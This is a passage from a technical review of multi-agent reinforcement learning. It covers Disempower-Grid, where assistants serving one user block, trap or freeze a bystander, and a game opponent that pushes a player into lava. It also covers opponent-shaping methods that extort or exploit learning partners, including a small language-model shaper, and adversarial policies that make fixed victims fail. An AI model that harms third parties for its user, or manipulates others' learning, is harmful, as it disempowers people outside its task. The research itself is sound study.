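In nine of ten simulated training runs, the three arms learned to lift the disk to about the target height of 1.36 metres. In the tenth, they lifted it to about 1.3 metres. When a single policy controlled all three arms with full information, all ten runs succeeded. Arms without the extra network learned poorly over the same 40,000 episodes, although they had the same information about the disk.

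Luo and colleagues also tested one policy of each successful kind on real robot arms, using a camera to track the disk. The camera had errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree, which at first made the grippers squeeze the disk repeatedly. They then trained both policies for another 8,000 episodes in simulation, with similar errors added and the target lowered to 1.25 metres. After this training, both policies lifted the real disk in about 12 seconds.

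However, the two numbers may not measure influence. In the published equations, the network's only input is the disk's current height and tilt. The arm's policy already receives both, so the network can't give the arm new information about its teammates, even though it helps the arm learn. The network is also trained to raise the arm's expected return, not to match what the other arms did. Comparing the two numbers with the forces that the other arms apply to the disk would test whether the numbers track influence.

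## An assistant that helps one person and blocks another

Agents that share a reward have a reason to keep out of each other's way, because getting in a teammate's way lowers that reward. An assistant trained to help one person has no such reason to keep out of anyone else's way.

An assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. Some researchers therefore train it to raise the user's empowerment, so that the user can reach more states whatever the goal turns out to be. In a gridworld from *AvE* (2020), blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can raise the person's empowerment by moving a block away. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the same idea for a coding assistant, and programmers in a user study preferred it to a baseline. Both studies have only one person and one assistant, so, as in Box Trapped, there is no third party who could lose.

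Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person, a bystander who shares the space with the assistant and the user it serves. A later version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and randomly generated layouts.

### The bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues define the bystander's disempowerment as the empowerment it loses when the trained assistant, with policy $\pi_A$, replaces one that acts at random, with policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

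$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A), \qquad J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t)\Big].$$

Here $E_B(s_t)$ is the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state they lead to. This is called effective empowerment because it uses a given policy instead of searching for the most informative one. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

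The definition does not include the bystander's reward. A bystander whose goal is on its own side of a blocked hallway loses empowerment but may still reach the goal as quickly as before. In some layouts, though, the assistant also significantly reduced the bystander's reward.

### A condition for disempowerment

The theorem concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. Let $Q_i(s,a;\pi)$ be the total discounted empowerment that person $i$ can expect if the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Let $V_i(s;\pi)$ be the same total when the assistant follows $\pi$ from the start. The user's gain and the bystander's loss are

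$$g_U = Q_U(s,a;\pi_A) - V_U(s;\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \ell_B = V_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}}) - Q_B(s,a;\pi_A).$$

An action is a local tradeoff if $g_U \geq \delta_U$ and $\ell_B \geq \delta_B$, where both thresholds are above zero. Write $\mathcal{H}(s)$ for the set of these actions in state $s$, and $d(s)$ for the discounted number of visits to $s$. The excess use of tradeoffs is then

$$\eta = \sum_s d(s)\,\max\big(\pi_A(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s),\; 0\big).$$

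The theorem assumes that the bystander gains at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ from everything else the assistant does. If $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$, the assistant disempowers the bystander.

For example, suppose the assistant makes 10 discounted visits to states with tradeoffs. It chooses a tradeoff 90% of the time, while the random assistant chooses one 20% of the time, so $\eta = 7$. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 nats from each tradeoff, the total loss is at least 1.4 nats. The theorem predicts disempowerment if the offsetting gains are smaller than 1.4 nats.

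However, this sum can count one loss several times, because $\ell_B$ already includes the future. If an assistant takes ten steps to build a trap that takes 1 nat from the bystander, the local loss may be 1 at every step. The sum is 10, although the bystander loses only 1. For the theorem to hold, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ has to cover this overcounting as well as real gains. Even then, the theorem mostly restates that the bystander loses overall if its losses exceed its gains. It doesn't establish how common such situations are, so Yang and colleagues also ran experiments.

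### How often it happened

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, which then reappears somewhere else. Neither person's reward depends on the other's. An assistant with a body walks around the grid and can move only the boxes next to it, while one without a body can move any box. In some versions, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

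Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of 5 by 5 cells for each of four sets of abilities. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts, while assistants that pursued the user's goal did so in 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%, in the same order. The last rate in each list is for the assistant that could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues describe the goal-pursuing assistant as inferring the user's goal, but in the experiments it observes the goal directly.

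With 100 layouts each, the differences of 6 and 5 points between the two objectives could be due to chance, but the differences of 27 and 69 points are too large for that. The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze people. Knowing the user's goal did not make the assistant safer for the bystander, because neither objective includes the bystander's losses.

The lower rates are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues state no minimum drop in empowerment for a layout to count. If an assistant had no effect on the bystander, random error in the estimates would still produce a small drop in about half the layouts. Rates of 43% and 56% could therefore occur without any overall harm, and the average size of the loss would be more informative. The researchers also designed four layouts by hand, one for each set of abilities in the first version of the study. These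 provide stronger evidence, because the bystander's loss was statistically significant in all four.

The random reference may also explain part of the 27%. An assistant that acts at random sometimes freezes the bystander too. If it did so on one step in ten and each freeze lasted three steps, the bystander would be frozen about 27% of the time. A trained assistant could freeze the bystander less often than that and count as harmless, although the bystander would be better off with no assistant. Comparing the trained assistant with one that does nothing would show this harm.

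Each generated layout starts with the user boxed in and the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore has a strong reason to move boxes, and the bystander has a clear route that can become blocked. Because of this setup, the rates don't show how often an assistant would cause harm in an ordinary room.

### Why another test found it in 106 of 110 layouts

In a separate experiment, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts (96%), compared with 27% to 56% for the same objective in random layouts.

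All 110 layouts are variants of one hand-designed map. They share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, with the user trapped in a corner and a hallway that fits only one agent at a time. Only the positions of the goal and the key that opens it change. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from blocking the way with a box. The experiment shows that the result on this map hardly depends on where the goal is, but it doesn't show that most maps would give the same result.

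The test for disempowerment was also different. A layout counted as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and the last five rounds of training. This compared the assistant with itself before it had learned much, rather than with a separate random assistant.

### Four ways to take away options

Yang and colleagues describe four ways in which assistants disempowered the bystander:

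- **Occupying its goal.** An assistant with a body can stop on the bystander's goal, which keeps the bystander from reaching it.
- **Building a bottleneck.** In the hallway map, the assistant pushed a box to the right while making room for the user. This closed the bystander's way out. The user would have gained as much if the assistant had stepped aside without moving the box.
- **Leaving it trapped.** An assistant can leave the bystander shut in behind boxes, because it gains nothing by letting the bystander out.
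- **Freezing it.** In the hand-designed layout with this ability, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on. More freezing went with higher empowerment for the user and lower empowerment for the bystander.

Only some of this harm was necessary to help the user. Leaving the box in the hallway did not help the user, and an assistant that could pull boxes could have moved it back. In another hand-designed layout, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it disempowered the bystander about as much.

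### What three steps can show

The experiments measure empowerment over three steps, so a box that closes a hallway five steps away doesn't affect the bystander's score until the bystander comes closer. In the later version, a freeze also lasts three steps, so it removes all measured empowerment as soon as it starts. If empowerment were measured over six steps, the bystander's last three actions would still count. The short horizon therefore makes a brief freeze look more serious than a distant but permanent barrier.

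The estimate also differs from the formal definition in that it varies only the bystander's first action and lets everyone move at random after that. Suppose a bystander in a long hallway steps left or right three times. Its effective empowerment is 1.26 nats if all three choices count, but only 0.22 nats if the first counts and the other two are random. The lower figure leaves out most of what the bystander could achieve by planning.

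The assistant also moves at random in this calculation, so the estimate leaves out how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander. For example, an assistant that waits beside a door and closes it whenever the bystander approaches has a large effect under the formal definition, but the estimate includes that effect only once the door is shut.

Finally, the people are simulated. In the later version, both follow a standard path-planning algorithm, and neither learns from being blocked repeatedly. A real bystander might take another route, complain or switch the assistant off. People might also give up on a goal after being blocked a few times, which would add to the harm.

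### Serving both people

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it on the 106 layouts where the original objective had caused harm.

They report that it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. The appendix gives counts of 51 and 55 layouts respectively, which would swap the percentages. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. In the other layouts it ended 0.59% below that level, a difference that could be due to chance.

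This protection significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's, compared with the assistant that served only the user. On the original map, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much the assistant should favor its user. Yang and colleagues doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because it requires knowing what actions each of them can take.

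Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose joint empowerment is a single score for the whole team. A sum of separate scores, by contrast, lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. If the user gains 0.7 nats and the bystander loses 0.5, the sum rises by 0.2.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that limits such trades. They measure a person's power, $I_h$, by how many possible goals the person can attain and how reliably. Being able to choose between two goals with certainty is 1 bit, and between four goals 2 bits. The power of a group is

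$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power.

Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and the assistant can raise the user to 4 bits by reducing the bystander to zero. The sum of their bits would double from 2 to 4, but with $\xi = 1$, $P$ would fall from 0 to about −0.09, and it would still fall however much the user gained. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each cannot offset taking a person's last bit if $k \leq 2^\xi - 1$, which means up to three others when $\xi = 2$.

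The objective can still favour disempowering someone who starts with more. If the bystander has 3 bits and the user has 1, moving both to 2 bits raises $P$ from 0.68 to 1. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the assistant may then have disempowered the bystander. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. They have analysed only small theoretical cases, so nobody knows how well the objective would work in Disempower-Grid.

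### Reducing empowerment on purpose

The assistant in Disempower-Grid gives the bystander's empowerment a weight of zero. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, gave it a negative weight. They wanted a video-game opponent that could adapt to new levels and abilities without new instructions. At each turn, the opponent looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

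$$0.5\,E_{\text{own}} - 0.5\,E_{\text{player}} + 0.1\,E_{\text{transfer}}.$$

The last term is the opponent's potential influence on what the player senses, which keeps the opponent close enough to interfere.

On a platform surrounded by lava, the opponent moved next to the player and blocked its way. Once it could push, it shoved the player into the lava and stopped it from climbing back. Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave the opponent the ability to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed it just before it died. The player stayed alive but too weak to get back to the platform, so the opponent still had someone to influence. When the researchers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die.

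Healing normally counts as help, but here it prolonged the player's helplessness. In another level, the opponent stepped on triggers that fired distant turrets at the player, so it could do harm without being nearby. These are selected demonstrations, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred. The opponent assumed the player moved at random.

Blocking and immobilising appear in both studies, but only Guckelsberger and colleagues rewarded them directly. This difference should matter when harming the other person brings no other benefit. In an empty room, for example, an opponent with a negative weight has a reason to seek out the player, while an assistant with a weight of zero does not. But a zero weight also gives the assistant no reason to undo harm it has caused, as with the box in the hallway.

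### When every agent seeks empowerment

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* studies what happens when all the agents pursue empowerment at once. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control over its own future. When each agent controls a single quantity, its empowerment is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{v_{\text{own}}}{v_{\text{noise}} + v_{\text{others}}}\Big),$$

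where each $v$ is the variance that one source adds to the outcome. With $v_{\text{own}} = 9$ and $v_{\text{noise}} = 1$, an agent on its own has 1.15 nats. If the others add a variance of 8, it has 0.35.

The first experiment joins the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own pendulum, and has the most control when that pendulum is upright. When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and kept it there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum back. Agents of similar strength often got both pendulums upright, though each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. The stronger agent restrained the weaker one without aiming to, by pursuing its own control, much as the assistant closed the hallway while helping the user.

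When the stronger agent maximised its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the same connection helped the partner get upright with much less strength than it needed alone.

In larger groups, the outcome again depended on whose empowerment the agents maximised. The second experiment simulates 125 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours, like birds in a flock. Without empowerment, they all eventually headed the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. When each maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

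In a version with 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock. The other agents lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

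## Shaping how other agents learn

Under LIO, agents change what others learn by paying them. Opponent shaping can also work without payments, through the ordinary moves of a game.

### Including the partner's next learning step

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns, which depend on both policies. If agent 2 is a naive learner, it changes its parameters in the direction that raises its own return:

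$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of its steps. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this step into agent 1's objective. Under their method, LOLA, agent 1 maximises the return it would get after agent 2 has taken the step. For a small step, that return is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

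The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Agent 1 therefore adjusts its policy in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

A naive learner would use only $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$. The rest of the update, which Foerster and colleagues call a second-order correction, is how agent 1 shapes agent 2's learning. It multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

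The full derivative has one more term, which measures how agent 1's policy changes the benefit agent 1 gets from agent 2's step. Foerster and colleagues left this term out, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) treats restoring it as key to stable learning.

### How tit-for-tat emerges

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent remembers the last round. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3. So cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

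A simplified version shows what the correction does. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ after its partner has cooperated and $q$ after its partner has defected. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. In the long run, the average rewards per round are

$$V^1 = -2 - \big[q + (p-q)y\big] + 2y, \qquad V^2 = -2 - y + 2\big[q + (p-q)y\big].$$

Agent 2's reward changes with $y$ at the rate $2(p - q) - 1$. It learns to cooperate only if agent 1 is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.5, agent 1's gradients are:

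| Parameter | Ordinary gradient | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (after cooperation) | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| $q$ (after defection) | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

A naive learner would lower both probabilities until it always defected. The correction raises $p$ and lowers $q$, which leads to tit-for-tat, where the learner cooperates after Agent 2 cooperates and defects after Agent 2 defects. Agent 2 then gains by cooperating.

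In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, and 81% of their play matched tit-for-tat. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to constant defection. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

### From reciprocity to extortion

The same correction can lead agent 1 to exploit its partner. In the simplified game, if $\eta$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5, $p$ settles at 0.75 once agent 2 always cooperates. Agent 1 then earns −0.75 and agent 2 earns −1.5. Agent 2 keeps cooperating because it would get −2 by defecting. If agent 1 lowered $p$ to just above 0.5, it could earn nearly −0.5 while agent 2 earned barely more than −2. Game theorists call such strategies extortion.

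LOLA was fairly mild in this respect. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned more than its partner (−1.28 versus −1.54), but both earned more than two naive learners paired with each other.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extended shaping over many learning steps. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole learning process as a game of its own:

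1. M-FOS chooses a policy for one episode, based on the policies both agents used in the episode before.
2. The agents play the episode, and its return counts as a single reward.
3. The partner learns from the episode, and M-FOS chooses its next policy.
4. After 100 such episodes, training adjusts M-FOS to raise the total reward, and a new partner starts from scratch.

M-FOS doesn't need to know the formula its partner uses to learn, but it has to practise on many fresh partners. Against a naive learner, it earned −0.51 per round and the learner earned −2.14. Constant defection guarantees at least −2, so the learner did worse than it would have against any fixed extortion strategy. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between near-extortion and outright defection. The learner improves in small steps, so it could not adapt fast enough to these switches.

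Even this exploitation raised the pair's total return, from −3.96 for two naive learners to −2.65, so the shaper helped if only collective return counts. The total rose because the exploited learner cooperated more, and each act of cooperation adds a point to the total whichever agent cooperates.

Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. They trained M-FOS with two algorithms and published the better result for each pairing. When trained with the other algorithm, PPO, M-FOS did not exploit LOLA, and both agents earned about −1.03.

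### The Coin Game

The Coin Game places the dilemma on a small grid, where two agents move around to collect coins. One agent is red and the other blue, and coins of both colours appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The pair's total therefore rises by 1 when an agent takes a coin of its own colour and falls by 1 when it takes one of the other's.

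In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate its partner's policy by watching it play.

In Lu and colleagues' version, two naive learners scored 4.25 each and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. When an M-FOS agent played a naive learner, the M-FOS agent scored 44.26 and the naive learner scored −24.62. Lu and colleagues also found that the naive learner became more likely to take its own colour, which suggests that M-FOS had steered its preferences.

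In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) give a different explanation. In their tests, the naive learner collected far fewer coins of any colour when it faced M-FOS. They argue that M-FOS, with its long head start in training, reached the coins first and left its partner little to learn from.

A newer test fits their explanation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the original M-FOS code in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. M-FOS scored about 71 and the naive learner −75. These scores are close to what we would expect if M-FOS took every coin, with equal numbers of each colour, because it would gain 1 point per coin and its partner would lose 1 on average. The pair's total was −4, compared with about +20 in the original paper, so the exploitation brought the pair no net gain here.

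### Language models and the shaper's payoffs

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The model chose each move by generating a single token, such as C or D. Its partner, a copy of the same model, learned after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper learned only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it had information about how its partner was changing.

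The table shows average rewards per round after training. For the first four games, both agents had the same standard payoffs.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its partner | Pair's total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.00 to 4.06 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 to 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 4.00 to 3.99 |
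| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 2.60 to 7.92 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 2.00 to 8.74 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the shaper could gain only what its partner lost. When two naive learners played Chicken, one always ended up giving way to the other. The shaper made its partner the one to give way, which moved reward between the agents without changing the total.

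Stag Hunt had the opposite result because the shaper's best outcome, 4 points for hunting stag together, is also its partner's best outcome. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag, even though nothing was done to make the shaper less selfish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required a change to the shaper's payoffs. Normally, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and exploiting a cooperator gives 4. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then had no incentive to exploit its partner, but it still had to teach a selfish learner to cooperate, and it succeeded. The pair's total of 8.74 includes the bonus, without which they earned about 5.9 of a possible 6.

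They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, and the outcome shifted to the shaper cooperating while its partner defected. This may be because the summed reward discourages retaliation. When its partner defects, a shaper with the bonus gains 1 point by defecting too, but a shaper with the summed reward loses 2, because the pair's total drops from 4 to 2. An agent that values the total too directly can therefore lose its means of discouraging defection.

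These results come from one small model and games with two moves, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested shapers only against naive learners, not against other shapers.

### Rewarding reciprocity

Instead of changing the payoffs, some researchers give an agent an additional reward for treating others as they treat it. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside imitators. An imitator receives the extra reward

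$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{im}} - N_{\text{inv}})^2,$$

where $N_{\text{im}}$ and $N_{\text{inv}}$ measure how nicely the imitator and the innovator have behaved, with recent acts counting more.

In their version of the Coin Game, for example, each coin taken from the other agent can count as −1. If the innovator has just taken two of the imitator's coins and the imitator has taken none, the imitator's extra reward is −4. Taking one coin in return raises it to −1. If neither has taken any, taking the first coin lowers the imitator's extra reward from 0 to −1. The extra reward therefore gives the imitator a reason to retaliate but not to take coins first.

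Imitators can also learn what counts as nice. An imitator uses a network to estimate how much each of the innovator's acts raises or lowers the imitator's own future reward, then applies the same estimates to its own behaviour. It doesn't need to see anyone else's rewards, but the method works only if both agents have the same actions and payoffs.

One innovator and four imitators earned a higher collective return than five selfish agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator regularly went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of that innovator together without imitators and kept training them, cleaning and collective return quickly fell. The innovator had cleaned because the imitators responded, and without them it no longer had that incentive.

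The response also has to come soon enough. In Cleanup, agents that merely copied the innovator's policy did no better than selfish ones. A copied policy changes over many episodes, so the innovator cannot connect the change to anything it did in the current episode.

Zhou and colleagues designed agents called Reciprocators that keep a running score with each partner. They measure the effect of single acts with a version of the value of interaction, which compares a partner's expected return after an act with its average. Write $v_t$ for the effect of the partner's act on the Reciprocator, and $w_t$ for the effect of the Reciprocator's act on the partner. The balance and the extra reward are

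$$B_t = B_{t-1} + v_t - w_t, \qquad r_t = B_{t-1}\, w_t.$$

Suppose two agents take turns at the gap in the corridor, and each blocks half the time. Stepping aside is worth +0.45 to the other agent and blocking is worth −0.45. If the partner steps aside, the balance rises to 0.45. On its own turn, the Reciprocator gains 0.20 for stepping aside and loses 0.20 for blocking. If the partner blocks instead, the Reciprocator gains 0.20 for blocking and loses 0.20 for stepping aside. Returning the favour or the harm brings the balance back to zero, so retaliation doesn't go on indefinitely.

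In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator earned −1.03 when paired with a naive learner, which earned −1.06. M-FOS gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator, earning −0.98 to its −1.06. In the Coin Game, naive learners partnered with Reciprocators took mostly coins of their own colour and still collected coins at nearly the best possible rate.

However, the score compares an agent's action with what that agent usually does. As a partner comes to cooperate reliably, its measured influence falls to zero, and the Reciprocator has less reason to reward it. Zhou and colleagues saw Reciprocators gradually start exploiting such partners, until the harm showed up in the balance and led them to cooperate again.

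Two methods from 2025 use no such reward for reciprocity. As Lee and colleagues describe them, Advantage Alignment shapes other agents using estimates of their values, or expected returns. Learning-aware policy gradients, or COALA-PG, trains an agent that acts on its own history of play, so it doesn't need to see the other agent's policy or rewards.

### Which results held up

Lee and colleagues wanted to compare these methods in a tournament, so they first checked whether their own versions reproduced the published results. They set nearly all the thresholds for passing in advance. The table includes two further methods: SHAPER, a simplified form of M-FOS from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), and LOQA, which also uses estimates of other agents' values.

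| Method and test | Published result or pass mark | Re-test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LOLA agents, prisoner's dilemma | −1.06 each | −1.04 each | Matched |
| Two naive learners, prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 each | −1.98 each | Matched |
| M-FOS against a naive learner, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 and −2.14 | −0.48 and −2.17 | Passed |
| M-FOS against a naive learner, Coin Game | 44 and −25 | 71 and −75 | Passed in 2 of 3 runs |
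| Two M-FOS agents, Coin Game | At least 15.4 in 2 of 3 runs | 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4 | Failed |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | At least 3.15 | 2.97 | Failed narrowly |
| Reciprocators, formula in the paper | 5 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 | Failed |
| Reciprocators, released code | 5 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 | Passed |
| COALA-PG, shaping experiment | At least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Passed |
| COALA-PG, mixed training pool | At least 0.5 | 0.035 | Failed |
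| LOQA | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's | Failed |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | No fixed number of runs | 0 of 6 | Failed |

The score of −1.04 comes from two LOLA agents playing each other, and the score of −1.98 comes from two naive learners playing each other.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS exploited naive learners more than in the original paper, but two M-FOS agents cooperated less with each other. In these checks, exploiting a naive learner was a more reliable result than cooperation.

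The failure of Advantage Alignment is weaker evidence. The method had no released code for the prisoner's dilemma, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on the code of LOQA, which failed its own check. They excluded both methods from the tournament. Their version of COALA-PG, for which no code exists either, played only the prisoner's dilemma.

The tournament covered the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. Lee and colleagues entered their own method, DUOS, a learned rule for updating a policy from an agent's own record of play. They scored each method from 0 for the worst entrant in a game to 1 for the best. Only four methods played all five games, and their average scores were 0.82 for DUOS, 0.71 for SHAPER, 0.61 for M-FOS and 0.39 for a naive learner. DUOS came first only in the prisoner's dilemma and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. In the Coin Game, it had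 learned to update its policy almost exactly as an ordinary learner would.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS did shape its partners. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time.

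### When the partner shapes too

Shapers got much lower rewards when playing one another than when playing naive learners. The table gives average rewards per round in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5.

| Pair | Rewards, in the same order |
|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.88 and 1.08 |
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96 and 0.90 |
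| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 and 1.35 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 and 1.53 |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 2.00 and 1.73 |
| Two copies of DUOS | 2.93 each |

M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only with naive learners, so they had learned to exploit partners that give in, and neither gave in. Training with other shapers can lead to cooperation instead. Lu and colleagues trained a version of M-FOS with naive learners at first and increasingly with copies of itself. Two such agents earned −1.01 each, close to the score for full cooperation. In re-tests by Lee and colleagues, agents trained this way earned 2.99 out of a possible 3 with each other, while M-FOS agents trained only with naive learners defected almost constantly.

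Another reason DUOS cooperates with its copies is its initial training. It played against itself for two-fifths of that training, and Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their rewards, so neither could gain by exploiting the other.

Two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma even though each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) notes that earlier work called this assumption "arrogant", because a LOLA agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in return. The same mistake hurts them badly in Chicken. Lu and colleagues used a version in which two agents that drive straight at each other lose 100 points each. Against a naive learner, LOLA drove straight, the learner swerved, and LOLA earned 0.94. Two LOLA agents both kept driving straight and averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about 0.

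Refusing to give in works so differently in the two games because their payoffs differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner defects does better by defecting too, so retaliation doesn't lower its reward in that round and can teach the partner to cooperate. In Chicken, an agent whose partner drives straight does better by swerving, so retaliation hurts both agents and benefits the retaliator only if the partner gives way first. In the tournament's milder version of Chicken, a naive learner mostly swerved against M-FOS and earned 0.98 per round. DUOS held its course and earned 0.11, and M-FOS's reward fell from 3.91 to 0.30.

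## One disruptive agent in a team

An agent can shape its partner only while the partner is still learning. If the partner's policy is fixed, another agent can search for behaviour that the policy handles badly. Researchers call this behaviour an adversarial policy.

An adversarial policy can block the victim, physically limiting what it can do, or distract it, so that what it sees leads it to act badly. The two are often hard to tell apart, because a victim that falls beside its opponent may have tripped over it or reacted badly to seeing it. Hiding the opponent from the victim's view separates these explanations.

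### Hiding the opponent

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used four games between pairs of simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another guards the goal. In Sumo Humans, each player tries to stay standing until the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

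The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The new opponent could play against the victim but had no access to the victim's neural network.

In You Shall Not Pass, this opponent won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the opponent with fixed values from a typical starting position, so that the opponent's body could still get in the way but its movements no longer changed what the runner saw.

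| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner doesn't see it | 78% | 1% |

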